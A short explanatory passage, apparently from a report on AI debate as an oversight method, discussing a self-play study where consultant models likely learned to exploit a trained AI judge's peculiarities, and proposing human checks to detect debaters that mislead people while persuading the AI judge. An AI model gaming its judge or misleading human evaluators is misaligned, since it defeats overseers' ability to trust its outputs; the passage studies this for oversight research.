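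The self-play study found little sign that debaters had mainly learned to exploit the trained judge's peculiarities. If they had, an untrained judge should have ranked the versions of the debaters differently. But an untrained AI judge based on GPT-4o ranked them almost the same way as the trained judge did, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so some of what they learned probably worked on one judge and not on the other.

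However, both judges were OpenAI models and may have shared weaknesses. The researchers did not show the trained debaters' arguments to people, so it is unknown whether human judges would also have become more accurate. A developer could find out by having people judge a sample of debates from before and after training, on new questions with known answers. If the AI judge's accuracy rose while the human judges' accuracy fell, the debaters would have learned to mislead people while still persuading the AI judge.
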